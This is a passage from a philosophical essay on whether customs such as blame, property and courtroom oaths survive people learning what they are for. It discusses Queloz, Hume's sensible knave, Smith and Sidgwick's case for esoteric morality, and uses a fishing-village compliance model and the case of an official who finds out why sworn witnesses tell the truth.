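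This removes any contradiction between the two beliefs, but people may still find it hard to keep both in mind when honesty is against their interests. A shopkeeper who is about to admit that she overcharged a customer last month may find that her theory of why people feel disgust at cheating does not reinforce her own disgust. Although she has never thought that the theory justifies her honesty, thinking about it may distract her just as she is about to confess.

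According to Nicholas Smyth (2019), a settled disposition to avoid violence simply is an instinctive refusal to commit violent acts. Once a person regulates it by reflecting on general consequences, it loses the sense that certain acts are out of the question. Smyth calls the result "reflectively induced practical alienation". *The self-effacing functionality of blame* (Queloz 2020) quotes this passage with approval. On Smyth's description, the damage comes from regulating the disposition, so a person who understood its benefits but never consulted them could avoid the damage. Still, she can regulate it in this way only if she knows, or thinks she knows, what it is good for.

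### The dispute over blame

Philosophers have debated these questions in most detail when writing about blame. Miranda Fricker argues in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2016) that the purpose of blame is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's. Queloz gives it the similar function of making people respond to moral reasons they have ignored. Victoria McGeer, Manuel Vargas and others conclude that such effects are what justify blame. Queloz argues that if everyone accepted this, blame would stop having those effects.

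He imagines a society in which everyone understands blame purely as a tool for changing behaviour. People there could apparently still blame others. Tom can blame a neighbour for torturing kittens without caring about kittens himself, if he thinks life goes better when people in general care about them. Tom has to say what was wrong with it, because if he only showed annoyance, the neighbour would learn to do it when Tom is out.

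The difficulty is getting the neighbour to accept the blame. If he thinks it is unjustified, he may feel bullied or afraid, but he won't feel remorse. To accept it, he has to see that he had a reason to leave the kittens alone. Before he sees this, the blame has done no good, so he cannot accept it for the good it has done. Once he sees it, he already has a sufficient reason to accept the blame, which is that he deserved it. So blame works only among people who think, at least some of the time, that wrongdoers deserve it.

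This argument seems sound about a society with no other idea of blame. It is less decisive against McGeer and Vargas, who want people to keep thinking in terms of desert and justify this by its good effects. A man convicted of drunk driving may believe both that he deserved it and that convictions are worth having because they keep drunk drivers off the road. Queloz replies that people will not go on believing both. If the effects really justify blame, desert begins to look like a useful pretence, and a person who sees it that way no longer feels bound by it, which Queloz calls the alienation effect. His own account avoids this by using the effects only to explain why people think in terms of desert.

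McGeer, following Philip Pettit, suggests that people should immerse themselves in ordinary blaming and think about its effects only when a "red light" warns them that the situation is abnormal. Williams had rejected this kind of separation because the same person has to blame and reflect within one life. Dale Miller (2014) thinks Williams's objection underrates the strength of the emotions involved. Even utilitarians nearly always feel resentment in the ordinary way, he argues, so occasional theorizing will not dislodge it. Queloz answers that reflection too weak to disturb people's resentment is also too weak to improve it, and is therefore of no use to the utilitarian.

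That is a good reply to a utilitarian who hopes to reform blame. Miller's point is also reassuring about the danger of explanations, because it suggests that a custom can survive a good deal of explaining if a strong natural emotion, such as anger or grief, supports it. A dietary rule or a day of rest may be easier to undermine because it may have less emotional support.

Anneli Jefferson (2026), in *Working out how blame works*, a talk to the Aristotelian Society in London, rejects Queloz's argument that the explanation of blame and its justification must be separate. Jefferson holds that someone could in principle justify blame by using a functional explanation to show that it has morally desirable effects. But no existing account of blame's function is developed enough for this, and a functional explanation may not show blame in a good light. This last point is also a problem for Queloz,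 who expects his explanation to strengthen people's confidence in blame. It will do so only if the function he describes is the main one. Someone convinced that people blame mainly to humiliate their rivals, for example, would have reason to blame less.

Queloz also allows, following Fricker, that people who know the point of blame can see when it has become pointless, and may then hold back even though the blame would be fully deserved. This is sensible, but it means that people sometimes act on their knowledge of what blame is for. A woman might stop blaming her elderly father because at his age it will change nothing. She still thinks he deserves blame, so on Queloz's view her idea of what justifies it is intact, but she has stopped because of its function. A few such exceptions do no harm with blame and may be kind, but they damage truthfulness more, because listeners cannot tell when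 a speaker is making one.

Much of this debate is about what a person could consistently think. Williams insisted that his objection to the utilitarians was philosophical and not "merely psychological". It was about what happens when someone reflects thoroughly, which hardly anybody does. Queloz's reassurance has the same limitation. He shows that a person can understand a custom's function and remain wholehearted about it without inconsistency, but not how many people in a real community would, and a custom's survival can depend on that number.

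### How many people a custom can afford to lose

A hypothetical fishing village closes its reef for two months every year. The elders teach that the reef belongs to the ancestors during that time. The closure also lets the fish breed. It benefits the villagers only if at least 80% of households stay away, because otherwise too few fish survive to make up for the lost catch.

A household that secretly fishes at night gains 3 baskets of fish. It has a 10% chance of being caught and fined 20 baskets, so the expected fine is 2 baskets and the expected profit is 1. A household will therefore keep to the rule only if breaking it would also cause shame or guilt that it would give up more than 1 basket to avoid. At the start, every household would give up 2 baskets to avoid those feelings, so nobody breaks the rule.

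Then a biologist explains to the village what the closure does for the fish. Most households are interested and keep observing the closure. Some feel a little less awe, and their reluctance to break the rule falls from 2 to 1.5, but they also keep observing it because 1.5 is still more than the profit. A few decide that the rule's only real purpose is to protect breeding fish. They can see that one boat makes no difference to the breeding, so their reluctance drops to zero.

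If this happens to 10% of households, 90% still comply and the custom survives. If it happens to 30%, compliance falls to 70%, which is too low for the closure to be worthwhile. Compliance may then fall further. Suppose shame keeps half of the remaining households from fishing, but only while at least 80% of households comply. Those households will now fish too, and compliance will fall to 35%.

The explanation unsettles three times as large a share of households in one case as in the other, but more than six times as many households end up fishing. The difference is even sharper near the threshold. If the explanation unsettles 20% of households, 80% go on complying, but if it unsettles 21%, compliance falls to 79% and then to just under 40%. So a biologist who has given the same talk in ten villages without harm cannot be sure that it will be harmless in an eleventh.

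The village could also protect itself by catching more offenders. If the risk of being caught rose above 15%, the expected fine would be more than 3 baskets, and households would stay at home even if they felt no obligation to. The custom would then no longer meet Queloz's dependence condition, and what the biologist said about the ancestors would not undermine it. This assumes that the extra patrols do not weaken people's sense of obligation, an effect known as crowding out.

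An explanation can also raise the inner cost. Suppose 30% of households had stopped believing in the ancestors before the biologist arrived, so their inner cost has fallen to 0.5 and they are preparing to fish. The biologist tells them that anyone who fishes now is taking next year's food from the neighbours. Half of these households do not like to think of themselves as thieves, so their inner cost rises to 1.5 and they decide not to fish. Compliance is now 85%, so the households that comply only if enough others do also stay at home.

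The timing matters a great deal. If the biologist comes a year later, when compliance has fallen to 35%, and persuades the same households, compliance rises only to 50%. Even if all the doubters were persuaded, it would reach only 65%, and the households that are waiting for 80% would go on fishing. These households do not dispute the biologist's account of the reef, and would stop fishing if they were convinced that enough of their neighbours would too.

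## Does justice survive the knowledge that people invented it?

The elders of the fishing village taught that the reef belonged to the ancestors, but the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that the rules of property began without any such story. In the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he argues that people invented these rules because they saw the advantage of having them, and only later came to think of keeping them as a virtue. So someone who learns what property is for learns only what its inventors already knew. But the inventors lived in small groups, where anyone could see that theft led to disorder, and a person in a large society may draw a different conclusion from the same knowledge.

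By "justice" Hume chiefly meant respect for other people's property. He gave similar accounts of keeping promises, obeying governments and chastity.

### Why honesty needs an invention

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume traced moral distinctions to the approval or disapproval people feel when they contemplate someone's character or conduct. He thought they are really judging the motive. They blame a father who neglects his child, for example, because the neglect shows a lack of affection. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, Hume draws from this what scholars call the circle argument. If an act is virtuous only because of its motive, that motive cannot be the wish to act virtuously, because the act would already have to be virtuous before anyone could wish to do it for that reason. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume on the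 Artificial Virtues*, compares this to a couple in which each person's only desire is to satisfy the other's desires. Until one of them wants something else, neither has a reason to do anything in particular.

Suppose a man has borrowed money and the lender asks for it back. If he grew up in a civilised society, he will say that keeping it would be dishonest. Hume accepts this reason but denies that it can be the original motive for repaying, since it assumes that returning loans is honest. He therefore looks for a motive that people would have without any rules of property. Self-interest fails because, when unrestrained, it is the source of all injustice. Concern for the public fails when the loan is secret because the lender is hiding his wealth. The public then has no stake in repayment, but the borrower still owes the money. Kindness towards the lender fails if he is an enemy, or a miser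 who will never use the money, or if the borrower's own family needs it more.

Hume concluded that the motive to be just must come from education and human conventions. He did not think this made justice arbitrary, since an inventive species would be bound to invent something so obvious and necessary. He also remarked that people who pay their debts are seldom thinking of the public interest, which is "too remote and too sublime" to move most of them. If that is right, most honest people in a settled society already respect property for reasons other than its function.

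### How a convention becomes a virtue

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, argues that people would fight over possessions because they care most about themselves, their families and their friends. Possessions can change hands undamaged, and there are never enough of them. By contrast, nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and a man who injures his neighbour's body gains no strength from it. Nobody needs rules about owning air, because there is plenty of it.

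Each person can see that it is in his interest to leave other people's goods alone if they will leave his alone. Once people have made this plain to one another, they begin to act on it. They do not need to promise anything, and could not, since promising is itself a convention. Two men rowing a boat together pull their oars by agreement, though neither has promised the other anything. The rule about possessions develops slowly, as languages do, while people suffer when it is broken and grow more confident that others will keep it.

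At this stage, people's reasons for following the custom are the same as its function, and Hume thinks self-interest is enough to make them comply. In a nation, though, someone who is tempted easily loses sight of his interest in keeping order. He still notices when other people cheat him. He also dislikes injustice to strangers, because he shares their distress through what Hume calls sympathy, the tendency to pick up other people's feelings. He comes to call injustice vicious, and since the rule is general, he applies the word to his own conduct too.

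Hume thought sympathy could shape what people approve of but was too weak to control their passions. Upbringing and reputation give it more force. Parents see that honesty makes a person more useful to himself and others, and that principles are stronger when habit supports them. So they teach their children that theft is shameful. Politicians praise honesty for the sake of peace. Anyone who wants to live on good terms with others has to treat honesty as "an inviolable law".

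The rule has to be general because the benefit comes from the whole scheme, not from each act. Hume says that when a good man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", he acts justly but the public suffers, and he may even ruin himself. If borrowers could keep the money whenever the lender was unworthy of it, lenders would have to guess what each borrower thought of them, and few would lend. By contrast, someone who comforts a frightened child does good whatever other people do. A person who understands this about property can explain why the miser should get his fortune back, but can also see that property would survive a single exception.

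### The sensible knave

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that no society could last without respect for property, but thinks that an occasional dishonest act will make him richer without doing society considerable harm. The knave considers honesty a good general policy with many exceptions, and thinks the wisest man follows the policy but takes advantage of the exceptions. An executor who finds banknotes in a dead man's desk, and knows that none of the heirs has heard of them, could reason this way without misunderstanding how property works.

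Hume admits that it is hard to answer someone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer. A man whose heart does not rebel against it has lost "a considerable motive to virtue", and will probably act accordingly. Hume says that honest people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh. They also see knaves ruined, because a man who means to cheat in moderation eventually gives in to a temptation he can't resist, and nobody trusts him again. Even a knave who is never found out has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

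The point about getting caught is weaker than it looks, since honest people see only the knaves who fail. A careful knave keeps his reputation and may even advise them. The point about character is good, but as Sayre-McCord observes, only someone who already values being just gets this benefit. So Hume gives honest people a reason to be glad they are honest, but he gives the knave almost no reason to change. *A 'Sensible Knave'?* (2012) reads the passage as a reluctant concession that injustice can be rational for intelligent, selfish people who feel no aversion to it. In the paper's interpretation, Jane Austen agreed and thought that without an afterlife to consider, people could also indulge other vices and still have a tolerable chance of happiness.

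A community can tolerate a few people like this. The greater danger is that an honest woman who learns everything the knave knows will lose her aversion to cheating. Hume's reply assumes that she will keep it, but some of his readers have argued that, on his own theory, this aversion depends on a mistake.

### An error or a noble lie

The philosopher David Gauthier made this argument in a 1992 article on the knave, which Sayre-McCord discusses. On Gauthier's reading, Hume assumes in the *Treatise* that the whole scheme of justice depends on every act of every person. People who believe this have a self-interested motive to be honest every time, and others approve of this motive as just. But the belief is false, as the knave sees. When people understand this, they lose the motive, and their conviction that justice binds them turns out to be an error. According to *Hume's knave and the interests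 of justice*, Gauthier and Stephen Darwall both think that Hume noticed the problem himself and, in the *Enquiry*, gave up his earlier account.

One sentence in the *Treatise* supports Gauthier. Hume writes that people in a large society do not easily perceive that disorder follows "every breach" of the rules, which implies that it does. But Sayre-McCord replies that only a page earlier Hume had written that a single just act, taken alone, may be harmful in every respect. Hume evidently knew about the exceptions before he invented the knave. This answers Gauthier's claim about Hume better than his worry about honest people. Many of them may simply assume that dishonesty never benefits anyone in the end, and a clear explanation of how property works would take that belief away.

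Baron (1982), in *Hume's Noble Lie*, argues that Hume's account makes sense only if the motive to be just rests on a mistaken view of what justice is worth. A noble lie is a false story told for the good of the city, as in Plato's *Republic*. On this interpretation, parents and politicians persuade people that justice is a virtue, and Hume did not believe it but tactfully kept quiet. He did write in the *Conclusion* that people will detest a theory that leads to harmful conduct, even if true, and that harmful truths "will yield to errors" that do good.

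However, Hume denied that politicians could produce moral feeling from nothing. He said the word "honourable" would be as unintelligible as a foreign language to people with no natural sense of approval. Sayre-McCord adds that it would be strange to count kindness as a virtue because it is useful but not justice, which is useful too. These are good reasons to doubt that Hume thought he was protecting a lie. If Baron were right, though, Hume's own book would threaten honesty, because a careful reader could work out that the praise of justice was misleading.

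### The missing motive

This dispute persists because Hume insists that justice needs some motive besides the sense of duty but never clearly says what it is. Rachel Cohon proposes that the sense of duty is enough for virtues that depend on conventions, so the circle argument does not apply to them. Sayre-McCord objects that Hume gives no sign of having made this exception. Don Garrett proposes that a just person treats the rules as inviolable. Sayre-McCord thinks this comes closer, but objects that such a person would keep rules that had lost their point. But Hume thought that a good man who fell among ruffians could pick up any sword within reach, whoever owned it.

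Sayre-McCord's own answer is that a just person wants to do her share in an arrangement that benefits everyone, if others do theirs. She can want this without thinking about morality, much as a guest helps with the washing-up. But she cannot know what her share is without a convention, so the motive is artificial in Hume's sense.

If this is what moves just people, explaining property does not weaken their honesty, because they care about the arrangement partly for what it does. The knave knows the same facts but does not want to do his share. An explanation could still release people from a rule by showing that the rule does not benefit everyone. On Sayre-McCord's reading, members of a permanent underclass who are forced to follow rules that bring them no benefit have no duty of justice to respect other people's property.

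Sayre-McCord makes justice attractive, but he adds something that Hume left out. *Hume's Justice and the Problem of the Missing Motive* (2024) openly relies on philosophical plausibility where Hume's text is unclear or does not address the question. That is a reasonable way to interpret a philosopher, though it cannot establish that most honest people have the motive the paper identifies.

### Hume's reflection test

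In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of the *Treatise*, Hume claims that the moral sense gains new force when we apply it to its own sources and find only what is "great and good". People who think of the moral sense as a bare instinct can still defend virtue, but those who trace it to sympathy with mankind can also approve of the moral sense itself and the sympathy it comes from.

Hume applies this to justice as well. Most inventions go out of fashion, he says, but justice serves the greatest of human interests, in all times and places, and no other invention could serve it. In the *Enquiry*, he says that enthusiasts have often tried to hold all goods in common, but returned to separate property because of the inconveniences. If so, a community that gave up property because of an argument would soon learn again that it needed it. In Williams's account of chastity, by contrast,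 people who have given up the concept cannot easily return to it.

Even the knave can pass the test, because he is glad that property exists and wants everyone else to respect it. Hume himself held that sympathy is too weak to control the passions, so thinking about the origins of justice could make the executor admire it more without making him any more likely to hand over the banknotes.

The result may also differ for chastity, which Hume treated as another invented virtue. As Sayre-McCord summarises his account, its purpose was to make men confident that their children were their own, so that they would support them. A woman who traces the rule to this source, and notices that it restrains her more than her husband, may not find it entirely great and good.

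Hume did not think explaining virtue was the way to make people love it. He compared himself to an anatomist, whose close view of the body has "something hideous" about it. The anatomist should leave it to the painter to make the figure attractive. But the painter still needs to know anatomy, and Hume thought his theory could likewise make moral teaching more accurate and persuasive.

### Smith's objection

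In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith doubted that people condemn injustice because they see what it does to society. *Parents, Politicians, and the Public* (Collison, 2016) quotes his remark that "even the most stupid and unthinking" abhor fraud, though few people have reflected that society depends on justice. A man who has a thousand guineas and loses one to a thief pursues the thief because he is angry about that guinea, not to protect the other 999. Likewise, people want a murderer punished for the sake of the person he killed.

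Smith admitted that people sometimes punish for the sake of the public. An army may execute a sentinel who fell asleep on watch, because his lapse put everyone in danger. But onlookers have to make an effort to accept this punishment and would be happy to see him escape it, whereas nobody is happy when a murderer escapes.

Collison replies that Hume never supposed people work out the public benefit each time. Hume was explaining how sympathy and upbringing first attached moral feeling to property. Anger at a blow needs little explanation, but taking a rich man's guinea does him no bodily harm and counts as theft only because a convention has made the guinea his. This is a fair defence of Hume's account of how the feeling arose, but it does not challenge Smith's description of ordinary anger.

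If Smith is right about that anger, teaching people that property is useful should do little damage, because their anger at theft never depended on believing it. A juror who has read Hume will still be indignant on behalf of a widow who has lost her savings. Anger protects honesty less when nobody in particular is hurt, as when a man understates his income to the tax office. It also guards better against other people's dishonesty than against one's own. The sentinel's case shows the risk of defending honesty by its public benefits alone, since an argument of that kind persuaded the onlookers without moving them.

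### Conventions that knowledge supports and conventions it exposes

Hume used the word "convention" for rowing, language, money and property. Rowing and language are coordination problems, like keeping to one side of the road, and understanding them does not weaken them. A rower who stops pulling gains nothing, because the boat turns in a circle. Property also allows free riding, and understanding it helps Hume's knave cheat safely. Sayre-McCord notes that Hume sometimes wrote as if coordination were the only problem, though he knew people would be tempted to cheat in secret.

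Money involves both problems too. A trader accepts gold because other traders do, and knowing this does not make him refuse it. A forger also knows it, and he needs everyone to go on accepting coins so that he can pass false ones. With property, neighbours may all be content with any clear boundary between their fields, but once they have fixed it, each could gain by moving the boundary stones at night. The size of the group also matters. If one of two rowers stops, the other notices at once, but in a galley with forty oars, a man who understands how little his own stroke adds can pretend to pull, and the galley will move almost as fast.

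## May those who know why a custom works hide it from others?

Hume's knave and the idle oarsman keep quiet about what they know so that they can cheat, but someone might also keep quiet to protect the custom. Burke was content for a qualified few to examine established practices, and some readers think Hume was telling a noble lie about justice. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued openly in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published in 1874) that this kind of secrecy can be right.

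Imagine an official in a ministry of justice, in a country where witnesses swear an oath before they testify. She goes through old cases and finds that witnesses who believe the oath binds them before God, or on their honour, hardly ever lie. Witnesses who see it as a useful device for getting honest testimony lie as often as people who have sworn nothing. So the oath meets Queloz's dependence condition, because it would fail if everyone kept it only for its usefulness. Her finding doesn't show that the believers are mistaken, but she expects there to be fewer of them once the newspapers report it.

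She could lie by telling a reporter that she found nothing of the kind, and if he believed her, he would have no reason to look further. She could refuse to answer his questions, in which case he would at least know that there may be something to find. Or she could decline to volunteer the finding, issuing no press release but answering truthfully if anyone asks. He could then learn it if he thought to ask.

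### Sidgwick's argument

Sidgwick, a utilitarian, judged acts by their effect on the general happiness, and he thought that most exceptions to moral rules could be public. A utilitarian might hold, for example, that a voter may lie to someone who asks how he voted in a secret ballot. If such lies make people distrust everything they hear about how others voted, that helps keep the ballot secret. The exception just makes the rule about lying more complicated, and it does no harm for everyone to know it.

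Other exceptions do good only while few people make them. Sidgwick observes that an army may break a bridge by marching over it, though a single traveller does not tend to destroy it. If everyone chose celibacy, the human race would end, yet people let anyone choose it because they count on most others wanting to marry. Most people still want to marry when they know that celibacy is allowed. The aversion to lying is different because it includes the conviction that lying is wrong. Sidgwick expected this aversion to "decay and vanish" if everyone agreed that people may lie when they like. So a person who exempts himself from a rule, but relies on other people's moral feelings to maintain it, has a reason not to tell them.

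Sidgwick concludes that it may be right to do something, and recommend it privately, that it would be wrong to advocate openly, and right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. If an act is certain to stay secret, it may even be right to do it when it would be wrong to recommend it to a friend. He admits that ordinary people reject all this and think secrecy cannot make a bad act good. But he thinks utilitarians should want people to go on believing that, because disapproval can restrain only acts that people know about, and because concealment damages a person's own habit of telling the truth. The opinion that secrecy can make an act right should therefore "itself be kept comparatively secret". If that proves difficult, it may be best for common morality to reject the opinion. A utilitarian may even hope that most people will avoid utilitarianism altogether, since its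 calculations are vague and complicated and they would probably do them badly.

On this view, the official has to estimate whom her finding would reach and what they would do with it. She might keep the finding out of the newspapers but tell the judges, so that they don't rush through the oath as a formality. Sidgwick notes that people already accept something similar, since they think a writer may legitimately put disturbing opinions in a book but that it would be wrong to express the same opinions in a public speech. He would not rule out a lie, but he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that approving a breach of a useful rule would do no harm.

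### The enlightened and the rest

Sidgwick says that these paradoxes would vanish in the community he hopes for, one entirely of enlightened utilitarians, where nobody could expect others to act on principles different from his own. He assumes that actual societies contain people at very different stages of intellectual and moral development, and that some exceptions might suit only people with exceptional "intellect, temperament, or character". He also supposes that common morality might rest on something other than utilitarian reasoning, so that one person's private opinion would hardly disturb it.

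The argument also depends on enlightened people correctly recognizing that they are enlightened, which is its least safe assumption. The official has concluded that witnesses would misuse her finding, but she has not discussed it with any of them, and she doesn't want to be known as the person who ruined the oath. Sidgwick remarks that when someone breaks a rule on principle, others will suspect selfishness if the breach is convenient for him. Their suspicion is a useful check on self-deception, but only if they know about the breach.

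Williams called the position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that manages a population through moral beliefs the elite does not share. The label suits the period, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) notes that Sidgwick served on Cambridge's Indian Civil Service Board and never rose above the imperialism and racism of his time. But Sidgwick's argument does not depend on empire. The official belongs to the same nation as the witnesses and may have to swear the same oath. Williams's charge still applies to her because she has power over them and uses it in a way they cannot object to, since they don't know about it. The charge would be weaker against a private scholar who made the same discovery and did not publish it.

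### Can one person do both?

Williams made a separate objection that would apply even without an elite. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), an essay on Sidgwick, he argues that utilitarian impartiality separates a person's theory from the dispositions that make up her moral identity. He rejected the same kind of separation between blaming people and thinking about the effects of blame.

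Suppose the official has to testify against a colleague she likes. If she thinks of her respect for the oath as a way to get honest testimony, she becomes one of the witnesses who lie. If she feels bound as the believers do, she does not accept her own theory of why the oath matters while she testifies.

A utilitarian official could answer that she need not think about the theory in court. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, distinguishes "indirect" theories, which let people believe the correct moral theory but advise them not to reason from it every time, from "esoteric" ones, which imply that some people should not believe it at all. A cook is indirect in this sense when she follows a recipe she could derive from chemistry. If the official can know the theory without reasoning from it in court, she has answered Williams but weakened the case for secrecy, since witnesses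 might be able to do the same. If nobody can do this, the oaths of the ministry's own officials are unreliable. She could reply that years of legal training have made her an exception, and perhaps they have, but she would need evidence beyond her own opinion.

### True, but better not believed

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued, against some critics, that a moral theory could be true even if it implied that people should not believe it. He called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory instead. Utilitarianism would be self-effacing if everyone would be happier believing in strict rules about lying and promising. Parfit imagined that Satan rules the universe and makes sure that believing the best theory has bad effects by that theory's own standards. Satan could not make the theory false by doing this. Parfit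 also allowed that a theory could be only partly self-effacing, in which case a few people should keep believing it and not tell the others that it is true.

Parfit and Queloz use "self-effacing" differently. Queloz's self-effacing practices can survive people knowing what they are for, while Parfit was discussing theories that people would do better not to believe.

Applied to the oath, his distinction means that even if publishing the finding would increase perjury, that would not be evidence that the finding is wrong. The good that comes from believing that God punishes perjurers is also not evidence that God does. Cholbi agrees that one can say without contradiction that something is true and that some people ought not to accept it. But this leaves open whether anyone may hide it from them, and Cholbi quotes Parfit's remark that to people who object to deception, "deception about morality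 may seem especially wrong".

### Rules that everyone could learn

The American philosopher John Rawls answered Sidgwick in his theory of justice by requiring people choosing principles for their society to choose ones that everyone could know and acknowledge. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker notes that Rawls traced this publicity condition through Kurt Baier to Kant, and applies it to moral rules in general. The rules must be suitable for teaching, guiding conduct and justifying one's actions to others.

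Rule-consequentialists such as Hooker hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose widespread acceptance would have the best expected results. A rule that permits secret exceptions does badly when everybody learns it. *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (Hooker 2016) asks how much anyone would trust neighbours who felt free to steal or lie whenever they could convince themselves that it would do more good than harm.

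The publicity condition applies less directly to the official than one might expect, because the rule that witnesses must keep their oaths is already public and she wants to hide only a fact about why they keep it. But a rule allowing officials to hide such facts would defeat itself if schools taught it, because every pupil would then wonder what officials were hiding about the oath. Rawls's later *Political Liberalism* (1993) is closer to her case. There he wanted the full justification of a society's political principles to be publicly available, though nobody would have to study it. If the courts' use of oaths should meet the same standard, she may not lie or refuse to answer when asked why witnesses keep their oaths, but she need not announce the reason.

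De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. They think it follows from consequentialism that an act can be right in secret and wrong in the open. They add that accepting this lets people be consequentialists while disapproving of some of what the theory implies. The disapproval may be a useful reaction that people should keep, not a sign that the act was wrong. In a 2014 book that Hooker quotes, they say that someone who justifiably breaks a good rule in secret and is found out should in some cases meet "a hostile public reaction", because otherwise people would conclude that the rule no longer held.

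On this view, the official may have been right to bury her finding, and a newspaper that exposes her may be right to condemn her. The position is consistent, but it means readers cannot tell from the condemnation whether she was protecting the courts or only her career. Officials who know this have less reason to take public criticism seriously.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that useful moral rules should be public, that people should make everyday decisions by them, and that nobody deserves blame for doing so. Hooker also argues that whether an act is wrong is closely tied to whether it deserves blame, so if the public rules determine who deserves blame, they should also determine what is wrong. His opponents tie wrongness to conscience instead, saying that people should reproach themselves when they have done wrong. Hooker replies that a utilitarian cannot say this consistently. A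 man who is paralysed and dying may realise that he has mostly failed to do the most good he could. Blaming himself would help nobody and spoil his last days, so by utilitarian standards he should not do it.

This shows that his opponents are inconsistent, but they can give up the point about conscience and keep the rest. They would then have to say that wrongness and blame often don't coincide, which Hooker calls counterintuitive and which Sidgwick had already accepted. Sidgwick thought it could be best for one man to do an act and for his neighbours to blame him for it. He gave the example of rebellion, which is sometimes justified, but there would be too many unjustified rebellions if people did not generally condemn rebels.

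De Lazari-Radek and Singer also describe a world with one genius and a million people of very low intelligence. The best rules for everyone to learn would be extremely simple, and it seems absurd to make the genius follow them. Hooker grants that his theory is less attractive there, and says he designed it for people of broadly similar intelligence. Officials and witnesses can be fairly described that way. Sidgwick's case for secrecy relies heavily on the assumption that people differ more than this.

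### A policy that people agree to in advance

In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) argues against three versions of the condition. As Cholbi reports his argument, nearly every moral theory requires people to prevent disasters, and some disaster might be preventable only if some people stopped thinking in terms of the theory. So nearly every theory would violate the condition in some situation.

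Cholbi answers that people who all accept a theory could agree beforehand to let some of them set it aside in an emergency, as a constitution may allow a president to suspend some of its provisions. Similarly, patients in a medical trial agree to take part without knowing whether they will get the drug or a placebo, and nobody has tricked them. The legislature could likewise vote, after open debate, to seal for thirty years all research on why witnesses tell the truth. The official would then keep a secret under a rule that every citizen could read. But the debate would encourage people to ask what the oath is for.

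### What the people who bear the burden know

Cholbi thinks that most objections to esoteric morality fail. A critic who says that a secret morality is no morality at all is trying to settle the question by definition. A consequentialist can count manipulation and elitism as harms that a larger benefit might outweigh. People ignorant of the true standard need not suffer unfairly, since others can judge them by the standard they were taught. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford condemned people who suppress their own doubts, and his principle would also condemn insiders who hide evidence from outsiders or make it look weak. But Cholbi points out that people sometimes have good reason not to pursue or share evidence, such as respect for privacy.

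His own objection is that secrecy deprives the insiders of evidence they need. Any moral theory imposes burdens, and the people who bear them can usually best judge how heavy they are. Suppose an old man testifies against his son because he believes God will punish him if he lies. The official can count the convictions that such testimony secures, but she cannot know how much the father suffered by testifying unless she asks him. Until she knows that, she cannot say that the practice is justified.

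She could interview the father without telling him her finding. Cholbi sees this difficulty and replies that once insiders admit they need outsiders' judgment about burdens, they have little reason to ignore it on everything else. This does not follow as easily as he suggests. A patient knows best how much his back hurts, but his doctor may still know better which drug to give him. With the oath, however, the father's opinion of the burden depends partly on what he thinks the oath is for. He may consider his suffering justified if God requires it, but not if it mainly saves the police some work. If so, his answers in such an interview do not show whether he would accept the burden if he knew the finding.

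### Lying, silence and not volunteering

Sidgwick had to make a choice like the official's. His fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, required him to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the doctrines of the Church of England. He had stopped believing some of them, and in 1869 he resigned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said much of the thinking in *The Methods of Ethics* came out of this struggle. In 1870 he published a pamphlet urging preachers to be as exact and sincere as scientists. He told his sister he wanted to "liberate my soul, and then ever after hold my peace", and from then on he did not openly criticise the church. He had apparently concluded that continuing the attack would not make people happier.

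Sidgwick would not make a false declaration, even to keep his job, but he was willing to leave other people's beliefs alone. Under his theory, the distinction between lying and staying silent has no special importance, since silence can have worse effects than a lie. But people who pool what they know, as in Williams's State of Nature, have a good reason to distinguish the two. They need one another not to lie, but nobody can tell everyone everything, and a guest at shiva does not deceive the mourners by leaving out Durkheim's explanation of mourning.

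Failing to volunteer a fact is harder to defend when someone depends on knowing it. If a witness asks the official whether the oath is just a way to make people tell the truth, the official can say that courts use it to get honest testimony, and that many witnesses also feel bound by it for reasons of their own. This is true, and it doesn't claim that the oath is *only* a device, which her research never established. If she says the oath is sacred without believing it, she is lying. A court clerk could properly say during a trial that it isn't his place to discuss the matter, but a minister whom the legislature has asked for an account of the courts could not, because answering is part of her job.

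A person can also advocate a less demanding standard than the one she believes in. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a teaching handout, sets Sidgwick's passage beside one from Singer's *One World* (2002). Singer argues that if demanding great sacrifices for the poor would put people off morality, it is better to advocate a less demanding standard. A campaigner who thinks people owe a third of their income could ask for a twentieth without lying, since a twentieth does help. She would be lying if a donor asked whether he owed more and she said no.

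### When anyone can find the explanation

Keeping a secret gets harder as more people share it. Suppose twenty officials know the finding, and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it in any year. The chance that it stays secret for ten years is 0.98²⁰⁰, which is less than 2%. Other researchers can also discover it from the same court records.

Sidgwick suggested that if concealment proved difficult, common morality should repudiate the doctrine. That may be practical for an opinion about ethics, which people can reject without getting any facts wrong. But the official's finding is a factual claim, so a ministry that repudiated it would be lying, and anyone with the records could show this. If someone did, the witnesses would learn that the oath works because people think it is more than a device, and that the authorities had been treating it as one. Someone who had sworn before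 God might be more upset by the second discovery.

Sidgwick made the doctrine of esoteric morality public himself, in a book that reached a seventh edition, by explaining why the doctrine should be kept secret. Accounts of what oaths, funerals and property rules do for a society are now just as public. A witness can look one up on the morning of the trial or ask an AI assistant for one. If the ministry publishes its finding first, it can add that nothing in the research shows the believers to be wrong, whereas a reporter who uncovers the finding later is more likely to write about the cover-up.

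## How have traditions treated the reasons for their own rules?

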